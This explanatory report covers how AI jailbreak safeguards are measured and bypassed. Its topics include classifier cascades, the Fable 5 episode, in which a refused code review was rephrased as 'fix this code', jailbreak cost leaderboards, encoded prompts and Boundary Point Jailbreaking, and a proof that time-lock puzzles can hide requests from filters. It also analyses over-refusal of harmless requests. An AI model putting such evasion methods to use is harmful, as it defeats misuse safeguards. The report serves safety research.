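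In the final version, a probe checks all traffic first and passes about 5.5% of it to a second classifier. The system then combines their scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The table compares this version with the earlier designs, including a new version of the 2025 design.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by testers | Real traffic blocked |
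|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. They found one vulnerability, which is too little evidence to show that adding the probe made the system more robust. At the plain cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one could easily be luck. Even at the rate for separate filters, the average would be 3.7, and testers would have about a 12% chance of finding one or none if discoveries were independent. The reduction in computation is much clearer. Researchers have bypassed deployed filters, and Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the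 bounty programme, using automated tools and substantial effort, found universal jailbreaks for the plain cascade.

### When both layers fail

Suppose a model's refusal fails on 10% of attacks and a filter misses 5%. If the failures are independent, both fail on 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5% of attacks. If every attack that the filter misses also gets past the refusal, both fail on 5%, which is ten times as many. In that case, the model's refusals add no protection to the filter's. The general rule is

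P(both fail) = P(refusal fails) × P(filter misses, given that refusal fails)

With independent failures, the last term is 5%. When the failures coincide as much as possible, it is 50%.

Attackers push the result towards the higher figure, because they keep looking for prompts that defeat both layers. Shared gaps in training could have the same effect. For example, if neither the model nor the filter has learned to recognise harmful requests in a rare language, translating a request into that language may defeat both.

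Layers that work in different ways should have fewer failures in common. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with those of a separate filter than the scores of two separate filters did with each other. Combining the probe with a separate filter also stopped more attacks than combining the two filters, even though it used less compute.

Independence matters across the steps of a dangerous project too. Sharma and colleagues imagined an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure based on their most successful tester. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting ten detailed answers in a row is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They offer this calculation only as an illustration. An attack that works on one step may be more likely to work on the next, which would raise the attacker's chances.

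### Wrongly blocked requests

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and the filter wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, roughly the increase that Sharma and colleagues measured. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the filter wrongly blocks about 4,000 of the other 999,900. Even if it catches all 100 harmful requests, only 2.4% of its blocks are correct.

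If the filter wrongly blocks 0.05% instead, wrongful blocks fall to about 500, and one block in six is correct. Most people whose requests the filter blocks are still innocent, so a developer who bans accounts needs more evidence than a single block.

An average can also understate how much a filter affects some users. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in wrongful blocks was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so a filter that hardly affects most users could constantly obstruct a chemist.

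### The safety margin

A developer can catch more harmful requests by lowering the filter's threshold, but the filter will then block more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests the safety margin.

The margin also limits what a jailbreak can achieve. Suppose a filter scores a routine search for software flaws at 0.6 and a request to build a cyberattack at 0.9, and a jailbreak lowers both scores by 0.3. The cyberattack request now scores 0.6, so it gets past a threshold of 0.8 but not a threshold of 0.5. At the lower threshold, the jailbreak gets only the routine search through. A stronger jailbreak could still get the cyberattack request past either threshold.

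The threshold is hard to set in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic sorts requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual uses such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), low-risk dual uses, and benign uses such as debugging. Searching for flaws counts as low-risk if other widely available models could easily find them, and high-risk otherwise. The filters are meant to block all prohibited and high-risk requests. They also block a large share of low-risk requests, which make up much of the safety margin.

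### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a larger safety margin than any of its earlier models. It offered selected cyber defenders the same model without the cybersecurity filters, under the name Claude Mythos 5. When Fable's filters detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

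Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours on a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic expected some jailbreaks to remain. It began keeping customers' data for 30 days to look for attacks the filters had missed.

According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials on the evening of 11 June about a report in which its researchers got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted the government that evening or the next morning. On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success.

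That afternoon, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the government's action as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

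Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, gives the clearest public account of it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable code that contained known or planted flaws. The model refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the fixes. Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

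The government feared that hostile users could reach the abilities of the underlying model. Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* that Mythos could find several flaws and combine them into an attack on its own. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that the Amazon findings convinced officials that jailbreaks giving access to such abilities were imminent. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the controls by fixing the problem or pausing access. However, little of the government's reasoning is public. Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter imposing the controls gave no specific details of the threat.

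Anthropic replied that no developer could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that recalling models over narrow ones would stop nearly all new releases. It also tested other models on the tasks in the report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

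These comparisons are good evidence that the Amazon researchers had not reached the abilities that made Mythos dangerous, but they can't show how far the technique could have gone. If weaker models could find all the flaws in the test, the test did not show whether the same request would have made Fable find flaws that only Fable could detect. Also, although other models could write the exploit, it belonged to a category the filters were supposed to block.

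Moussouris objected to calling the technique a bypass, since defenders need AI models to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes. Kahn points out that an attacker could use the same process, because the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Moussouris accepted that the abilities overlap, but argued that developers could not remove this ability without making the model worse for defence. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter against the controls, which about 100 security professionals signed. They argued that other models could do similar work and the controls took the best tools away from defenders. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the Amazon report, so the letter shows the profession's view of the policy more than its view of the evidence.

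The government began to relax the controls on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure does not measure protection against other techniques. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defence, and Anthropic's own account supports her on this point. Anthropic described the behaviour in the report as routine defensive work that its filters had been blocking out of caution, so the new classifier mostly restored part of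 that safety margin.

The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. Anthropic and several other companies also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, welcomed the end of the controls but wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

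Anthropic has since narrowed the safety margin. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the biology filter's constitution to set out harmless uses in detail, then retrained the filter. In tests, this cut biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the next version could search for software flaws but still could not write exploits. Less than three months after the export controls, Anthropic had decided to allow the search for flaws that Fable 5 had refused in Amazon's test. Partly because of this change, users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions from the cybersecurity filters.

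The remaining filters still seem to reduce performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, but Fable scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, while Mythos scored 60.9%. Anthropic thinks the filters probably lowered Fable's score, because they diverted some tasks to a weaker model.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) kept the same division. Anyone can use Fable with its filters, while organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply for access to Mythos. Vetting customers gives Anthropic information that a filter cannot get from a request, such as who is asking and whether they have permission to test the target system.

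## How hard is it to jailbreak today's models?

The difficulty depends on the model, the kind of harmful request and the method of attack. Researchers have measured it in hours of expert work, in dollars and in computation, and some have also checked the quality of a jailbroken model's answers. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards between models. It recommends that developers report both how easily people can bypass their safeguards and how well the model performs when they do.

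### Hours of expert work

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. Its experts pose as attackers and record how long they take to find one. The institute reports that the jailbroken systems reliably give answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The best-known comparison is between the system that took 10 minutes to jailbreak and the one, released six months later, that took more than seven hours. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, the institute's Xander Davies called attack time a "pretty rough metric". One problem is that luck affects how long it takes to find an attack. If the two systems were equally hard to jailbreak, and an expert had the same small chance of success in every minute of work on either, the second search would still take at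 least 40 times as long as the first in about one pair of tests in 41. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but two searches can't give a precise ratio. The stronger sign of progress is that a publicly known technique was enough for the first system, while the second required a new one. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

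Seven hours is also close to the best result in the institute's report, because developers defend biology more heavily than almost any other domain. Experts needed far less time to jailbreak another recent model in the same domain, and a model that was hard to jailbreak for biology was much easier to jailbreak for other requests. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some systems, and some malicious requests needed no jailbreak at all. The institute attributes these differences mainly to how much effort each company puts into its defences and where it applies them. For example, an extra monitoring model may cover only one kind of misuse. Misuse may also be easier to block without obstructing other users in areas with few legitimate uses.

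More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a difficult science test, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in attack success rates (R² = 0.097).

### The price of a universal jailbreak

In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online communities. Twenty-three are ways to present the harmful request, such as a role play or a document with a gap to fill. Twenty-one add support, such as a persona or a false claim of authority, and 17 change the form of the text, for instance by encoding it or turning it into an image. The other six are fixed follow-up messages.

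These blocks make more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 at random and had one experienced red-teamer assemble 500 more. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If it worked on at least half of the requests in a domain, they tried 24 new requests, and if it worked on half of those, they ran all 72 for that domain. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72.

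| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

About three in four of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, even though the expert had not tailored them to any model. The expert's attacks were most successful in the same domains as the random ones, so the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more effectively. A newer model was not always safer. None of the ten biology jailbreaks that the expert's combinations exposed in Grok 4.3 worked on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had about as many jailbreaks or more in every other domain.

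The dollar figures depend heavily on how FAR.AI calculates them. Those in the table are the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts this figure at $24 for cyber, Grok 4.5's weakest domain. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to confirm that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who screens each combination on eight requests and tests the promising ones on about 100. This attacker would spend $206 in the same domain, or $954 without the screening. The models ranked the same under every setting the researchers tried. All the estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

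The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound, since no attack succeeded. If *n* random combinations all fail, we can be 95% confident that the share that would work is below about 3/*n*, or 0.3% for 1,000 combinations. FAR.AI's bound is roughly what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak if the share that work were right at that limit. A failed search twice as long would have roughly doubled the bound. The true cost could be much higher, and the collection might contain no universal jailbreak for these models. The random search also found none in biology for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the more than hundredfold gap between models does not extend to biology.

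### How the judge affects the count

Timm and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to grade each reply on how fully it complied, whether it addressed the attacker's actual request, and how much of a prepared list of harmful details it contained. A reply had to pass all three checks to count as a success. FAR.AI's red-teamers then labelled 600 replies by hand. The automated judge agreed with the final human labels on 89.0% of them. It wrongly passed 2.3% of the replies that people labelled failures and missed 23.6% of those they labelled successes.

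At these error rates, an attack that really worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the threshold for a universal jailbreak. In biology, the judge missed a third of the real successes, so an attack that worked every time would score about 67%. Biology safeguards may therefore look stronger than they are, partly because of the judge's errors. The effect is probably smaller than these figures imply, because the researchers chose the labelled replies to include many apparent failures, and because ten attacks on Grok 4.3 passed the threshold in biology.

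The judge's misses are less likely to explain the clean results of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because the human reviewers found no successful jailbreaks in a random sample of 200 replies from two of the companies' earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two models, while the UK AI Security Institute found one for every system it tested. These results are compatible because the institute's experts could learn from each refusal and invent a new technique, while FAR.AI fixed its 1,500 combinations in advance. FAR.AI also excluded attacks that search for a weakness in a particular target, partly because running such a search for every model and request would cost too much. Timm and colleagues note that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

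The institute's report also covers only models released up to October 2025, whereas FAR.AI's leaderboard covers the leading models of July 2026. Fable 5 may well be harder to jailbreak than any model in the report, since the institute did not complete a universal jailbreak in its brief test of Fable 5. FAR.AI describes the leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

Other results show how much a fixed test can miss. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran a large set of safety tests on 121 models. One test used a fixed set of jailbreaks based on the techniques in *Jailbroken*, and another used PAIR, which adapts its prompts to the target. The first two columns of figures give scores for resisting these attacks, and the last for answering harmless requests that sound unsafe. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

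| Model | Fixed jailbreaks | PAIR | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 96 | 80.7 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 75 | 65.9 |
| Grok 4 | 96.8 | 23 | 71.4 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 20 | 91.2 |
| Phi-4 | 96.4 | 10 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7 | 99 | 43.2 |

On the fixed test, these six models score within five points of each other, so a company would see almost no difference between Grok 4 and Claude 4.5. On PAIR, they are 73 points apart. The overall jailbreak robustness score is the average of these two tests and a third that uses ciphers, and it gives Grok 4 a respectable 73. A good score against PAIR is limited evidence of robustness, because the attack dates from 2023 and stronger adaptive attacks exist.

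The tested models that were harder to jailbreak also tended to refuse more harmless requests, with a correlation of −0.39 between the two scores. Qwen3.5-27B resisted nearly every attack but did badly on harmless requests that sounded unsafe. Claude 4.5 resisted almost as well and did much better on the harmless requests, so the trade-off varies between models.

### Counting computation

The attack success rate hides differences in effort. Suppose one model complies with a harmful request immediately and another complies on the tenth attempt. If the test allows ten attempts, both have a success rate of 100%. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Running a model takes about

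C ≈ 2NL

operations, where N is the number of parameters and L is the number of tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 4.2 trillion operations to process 300 tokens. The researchers added up the cost of running the target, the judge and any attacking model, and included the cost of computing gradients. They then plotted the share of requests on which an attack had succeeded against the average computation used.

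The next table shows the average computation per request, in trillions of operations, that each attack needed to succeed on half of the requests. The template attack picks at random from eight known techniques, such as role play and Base64. Tülu 3 is an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training.

| Target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
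| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning | Not reached | Not reached | 52.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B after all training | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |

Templates were the simplest attack and needed the least computation, about one-eighteenth as much as GCG against the larger Qwen model. But the researchers allowed only ten steps per attack, which is very few for GCG.

The larger Qwen model seems 20 times as hard to attack with GCG as the smaller one, probably mostly because it takes more compute to run. It has about 14 times as many parameters, so each step of the search would take about 14 times as much compute even if the model were no more robust. The larger model also seems somewhat more resistant, since GCG's success rate within ten steps was 99% on the smaller model and 73% on the larger one.

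Later training made Tülu 3 easier to jailbreak. Jailbreak templates succeeded within ten attempts on 50% of requests after supervised fine-tuning and on 90% after all training. The later stages included direct preference optimisation, so this result doesn't fit Meade and colleagues' finding that preference-trained models were harder to jailbreak. It suggests that the goal of training matters more than the method.

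Safety training also had mixed effects. A version of Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning to be safer took more computation to jailbreak with PAIR (44.8 trillion operations, up from 31.3) and slightly more with templates, but GCG's success rate against it rose from 36% to 67%. Within a single model, the computation needed also varied by up to about five times between kinds of harm.

Computation is a poor measure for closed models. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that outsiders usually can't calculate how much computation a closed model uses, and that a single total combines resources with different limits. It proposes giving every attack the same number of calls to the target model. For a customer of a closed model, the number of calls may be the tightest limit, because each call gives the developer another chance to notice the attack and block the account. Someone attacking a downloaded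 model doesn't face that risk and pays mainly for computing time.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) counts the tokens each attack uses. In its comparison, PAIR had a high success rate but used many more tokens per query than several other attacks with competitive rates. An attack that looks best on success rate alone may therefore be a bad choice for someone with a small budget.

### Is the answer any good?

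Most of these measures count a jailbreak as successful if the model appears to help. StrongREJECT, a scoring method introduced in 2024, rates how specific and convincing the replies are. The paper introducing it found that many published attacks produced replies that looked compliant but were worse than the model's answers to ordinary requests.

A convincing answer can still be wrong, and judging a bomb design takes expertise that most human graders lack. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, raised this problem and another: without an unguarded model for comparison, nobody can tell how much worse the jailbreak made the answer. They trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, for example in mathematics, then jailbroke them and marked the results. The jailbreak tax is the share of performance that the jailbreak costs:

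tax = (A_unguarded − A_jailbroken) / A_unguarded

where A is accuracy. If an unguarded model answers 80% of questions correctly and a jailbroken one 60%, the tax is 25%. Across eight jailbreaks and five sets of questions, *The Jailbreak Tax* reports a consistent drop in usefulness. The size of the drop depended on the attack. It was close to zero for many-shot jailbreaking and over 90% for attacks such as PAIR, perhaps because rewriting a question can change what it asks.

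The jailbreak tax is much smaller for recent models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless biology and science questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning set to the maximum, lost 7.7%.

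Much of the difference comes from ciphers, which 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used and weaker models often can't decode. Jailbreaks that added more text to the prompt also reduced performance more, and performance fell more on questions that required reasoning than on questions of recall. Averaged across the models, it fell 21.8% on the question set that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least.

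The average performance loss across jailbreaks matters less than the loss from those that still work. Zhu and colleagues ran the jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology requests and checked the results with Anthropic's current filter. The filter blocked most of the jailbreaks nearly every time. One cipher got past it in 52–92% of cases, depending on the model, but reduced the model's performance by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking got past it in 92–100% of cases and reduced performance by less than 5%.

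Boundary Point Jailbreaking is an automated black-box attack. It repeatedly queries the system to find a string that makes the filter treat a harmful request as safe. The attacker puts the string before the request and leaves the request unchanged, which is probably why the model answers almost as well as usual. Strings that fooled the filter more thoroughly didn't make the answers worse. FAR.AI's leaderboard excludes the attack because it adapts to its target.

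These results come from one family of models and from multiple-choice questions, which are easier than writing a complete laboratory procedure. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%, even on a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful. Jailbreaks may therefore still considerably reduce performance on complex projects. But Zhu and colleagues rightly advise developers not to count on this reduction when arguing that a model is safe to release, because at least one effective attack largely avoids it.

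FAR.AI did not check whether the answers it obtained were accurate. Timm and colleagues cite research by Zhu and colleagues as evidence that jailbreaks stop reducing performance as models improve. This goes further than the research supports, since some long or encoded prompts still reduced performance. Zhu and colleagues also did not test Grok or Gemini models, where FAR.AI found its universal jailbreaks. Some of the 385 jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 may give poor answers, but the gap between hundreds of jailbreaks and none is too large for answer quality to explain.

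### Scoring severity

Two jailbreaks that cost the same to find can differ greatly in the harm they allow. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output that matches the work of experts or greatly speeds it up.
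- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work can score zero.

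The sum of the scores determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is automatically level 0. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness, but they can't lower it.

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If the model had found it that month, when presumably no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. The same result today would rate level 0, because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

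Because the scores are added, a secret technique that gives attackers expert abilities could get the same total as a well-known one that helps them only moderately, although the secret one could do far more damage if it leaked. Reviewers can partly correct for this by raising a level.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the system to CVSS, the standard scale for rating the severity of software flaws. The Forum's system grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match the first three of Anthropic's axes.

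Raters using any such scale have to agree on which existing tools are the baseline for capability gain. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models could have put the reported technique at level 0 on the company's own draft scale, but a rater who found that comparison unconvincing would have rated the technique higher.

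## Are jailbreaks unavoidable?

The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system in its published tests. Developers may not yet have built good enough defences, or such defences may be impossible. Several papers try to prove impossibility for certain kinds of defence. How well each proof applies to real systems depends on its assumptions about the model, the attacker or the filter.

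### A model as a mixture

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two probability distributions over text:

P = *w*P₋ + (1 − *w*)P₊

P₋ is the badly behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and *w* is the weight of the bad component before the model reads a prompt. The components could correspond to groups of writers in the training data whom the model has learned to imitate, and need not be separate parts of the network.

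A prompt shifts the weight towards whichever component was more likely to have written it. By Bayes' rule, the odds of bad to good after the prompt are

*w*/(1 − *w*) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt)

Suppose the bad component starts at 0.1%, and the attacker adds sentences that are each three times as likely under the bad component as under the good one. Each sentence then triples the odds of the bad component.

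| Sentences added | Odds of bad to good | Weight of the bad component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.03 to 1 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 0.24 to 1 | 19.6% |
| 7 | 2.2 to 1 | 68.6% |
| 10 | 59 to 1 | 98.3% |

If training cut the bad component's starting weight by a factor of a thousand, to one in a million, the attacker would need only six more sentences (13 instead of seven) to make that component the more likely one.

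The general theorem scores behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). It assumes that the bad component's average score is at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. For any small ε, some prompt then brings the whole model's average below γ + ε, and it needs no more than about

(1/β)(log 1/*w* + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences. Here β is a lower bound on how strongly each sentence favours the bad component, measured as an average log-likelihood ratio. In the example β is ln 3, or about 1.1, so with ε = 0.1 the limit is about ten sentences.

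Wolf and colleagues extend the result to models with a protective system prompt. The attacker may need a longer prompt, but the extra length grows only in proportion to the protective text. In a conversation, the model's own refusals also count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to outweigh them.

### Are real models such mixtures?

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They could not extract a bad component from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used it as a substitute. They then fed the copy's sentences to the original model. Its replies turned disagreeable after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. A protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

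The researchers estimated starting weights between about 1 in 66 million and 1 in 10 trillion for the behaviours they measured. Each sentence shifted the odds by a factor of at least 150, so such tiny weights gave little protection. The estimate of β was about five times higher for the chat model than for its base model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt.

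The experiment provides little evidence about dangerous instructions. A model needs no expertise to be disagreeable, and the theory's score covers only the next sentence, whereas a novice seeking such instructions needs a long, correct answer.

In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Gleave, who co-founded and leads FAR.AI, gives a reason to expect something like a mixture. A model has too few parameters to memorise its training text, so it has to learn a compact representation of who is writing. On this view, jailbreaking a model means getting it to write as someone who always says yes.

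Many-shot jailbreaking fits the theory only partly. Safety training made harmful replies less likely at first but did not slow the effect of added examples. This resembles the theory, where lowering *w* leaves β unchanged. But if β were constant, each example would raise the log-probability of a harmful reply by about the same amount until that probability levelled off. Anil and colleagues instead found a power law, in which each example adds less than the one before. Wolf and colleagues allow for a β that shrinks as the prompt gets longer, in which case the attacker needs more text than the basic formula suggests.

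The mixture equation alone assumes very little, because one can write any probability distribution as a mixture. The strong assumption is that a single *w* above zero works for text of every length. This requires the model to give any run of bad text at least *w* times the probability that the bad component gives it. Suppose training made a model give each further bad sentence a tenth of the probability it has under the bad component. After *n* sentences, the probability of the whole text would be 10^*n* times lower than under the bad component. No fixed *w* above zero would fit, so the theorem would not apply. Safety training that mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply does not achieve this, but the theorem does not rule out training that does.

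Real models read text of limited length and give every token at least a tiny probability. For any length limit, a model can therefore be described as a mixture in which the bad component has some weight *w* above zero. Training cannot bring *w* to exactly zero, but it could make *w* so small that the prompt needed for a jailbreak is longer than the model accepts. A bad component can also lack the knowledge to carry out a harmful request. Filtering dangerous facts out of the pretraining data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, limits what an attacker gains by shifting weight to that component.

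A strict limit on prompt length would help in theory. With a limit of ten sentences and the ratio of three, the bad component stays below 1% if it starts below about 1 in 6 million. But such a limit would make the model useless for long documents or programming. Gleave points out that context windows are growing instead, which makes it exponentially harder to cover attacks in training.

Wolf and colleagues also consider a developer who samples *n* replies and sends the best-behaved one. The attacker then needs only (log *n*)/β more sentences, or about four for 100 replies in the example. This system always sends one of the replies, whereas a filter can block them all. If a prompt works because its sentences are far more typical of a bad writer, a filter can also learn to recognise such sentences. The attacker then has to disguise them so that the filter misses them but the model can still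 read them.

### Hiding a request from a filter

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, an attacker can write jailbreak prompts that a filter cannot distinguish from harmless ones. Their main theorem applies to filters that run much faster than the model and cannot see its weights or activations, and it assumes that a certain kind of cryptographic puzzle exists.

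The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. The creator of the standard version picks two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and multiplies them to get *n*. The puzzle is to find

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where *r* is a random number, *t* sets the difficulty, and "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. The solver starts with *r* and squares it *t* times, taking the remainder each time. Using more computers does not help, because each squaring needs the result of the last one.

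The creator has a shortcut, because anyone who knows *p* and *q* can replace the exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). If *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the solver has to do ten squarings. The creator divides 2^10, or 1,024, by 60, gets a remainder of 4 and finds the answer, 2^4 = 16, almost at once. A real puzzle uses enormous primes and a much larger *t*.

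The attacker encrypts a harmful request with a key derived from the solution to a puzzle. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. The attacker then uses these bits in place of the random numbers a language model uses to pick its words. For example, where two next words are equally likely, a 0 selects one and a 1 selects the other. The resulting prompt has the same statistics as any harmless prompt from that language model. The target model reverses the process to recover the bits, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request. A filter without time to solve the puzzle detects nothing unusual.

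The harmless prompts have to be varied enough to hide the message, since a choice among eight equally likely prompts can hide only three bits. Ordinary users' prompts easily meet this condition. The assumption that the filter is faster than the model is also realistic, because developers want filters that add little computation.

The target model is much less realistic. Ball and colleagues construct one that decodes prompts and solves puzzles, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. Their theorem shows that some models cannot be protected by such a filter, but it doesn't show this for all models. An attacker could explain the decoding procedure to an ordinary model that can run code, but the filter would also receive the explanation.

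Simpler versions of the trick, such as an encoding that the model can read and the filter cannot, work on ordinary models. A developer can respond by teaching the filter that encoding. This would not help against a time-lock puzzle, because even a filter that knew the whole procedure would lack the time to carry it out.

The theorem does not rule out other defences. A probe can read the model's activations, which the theorem's filters cannot access, so the probe might detect the request once the model has decoded it. A developer can also store conversations and use more computation to check suspicious ones later, when speed matters less.

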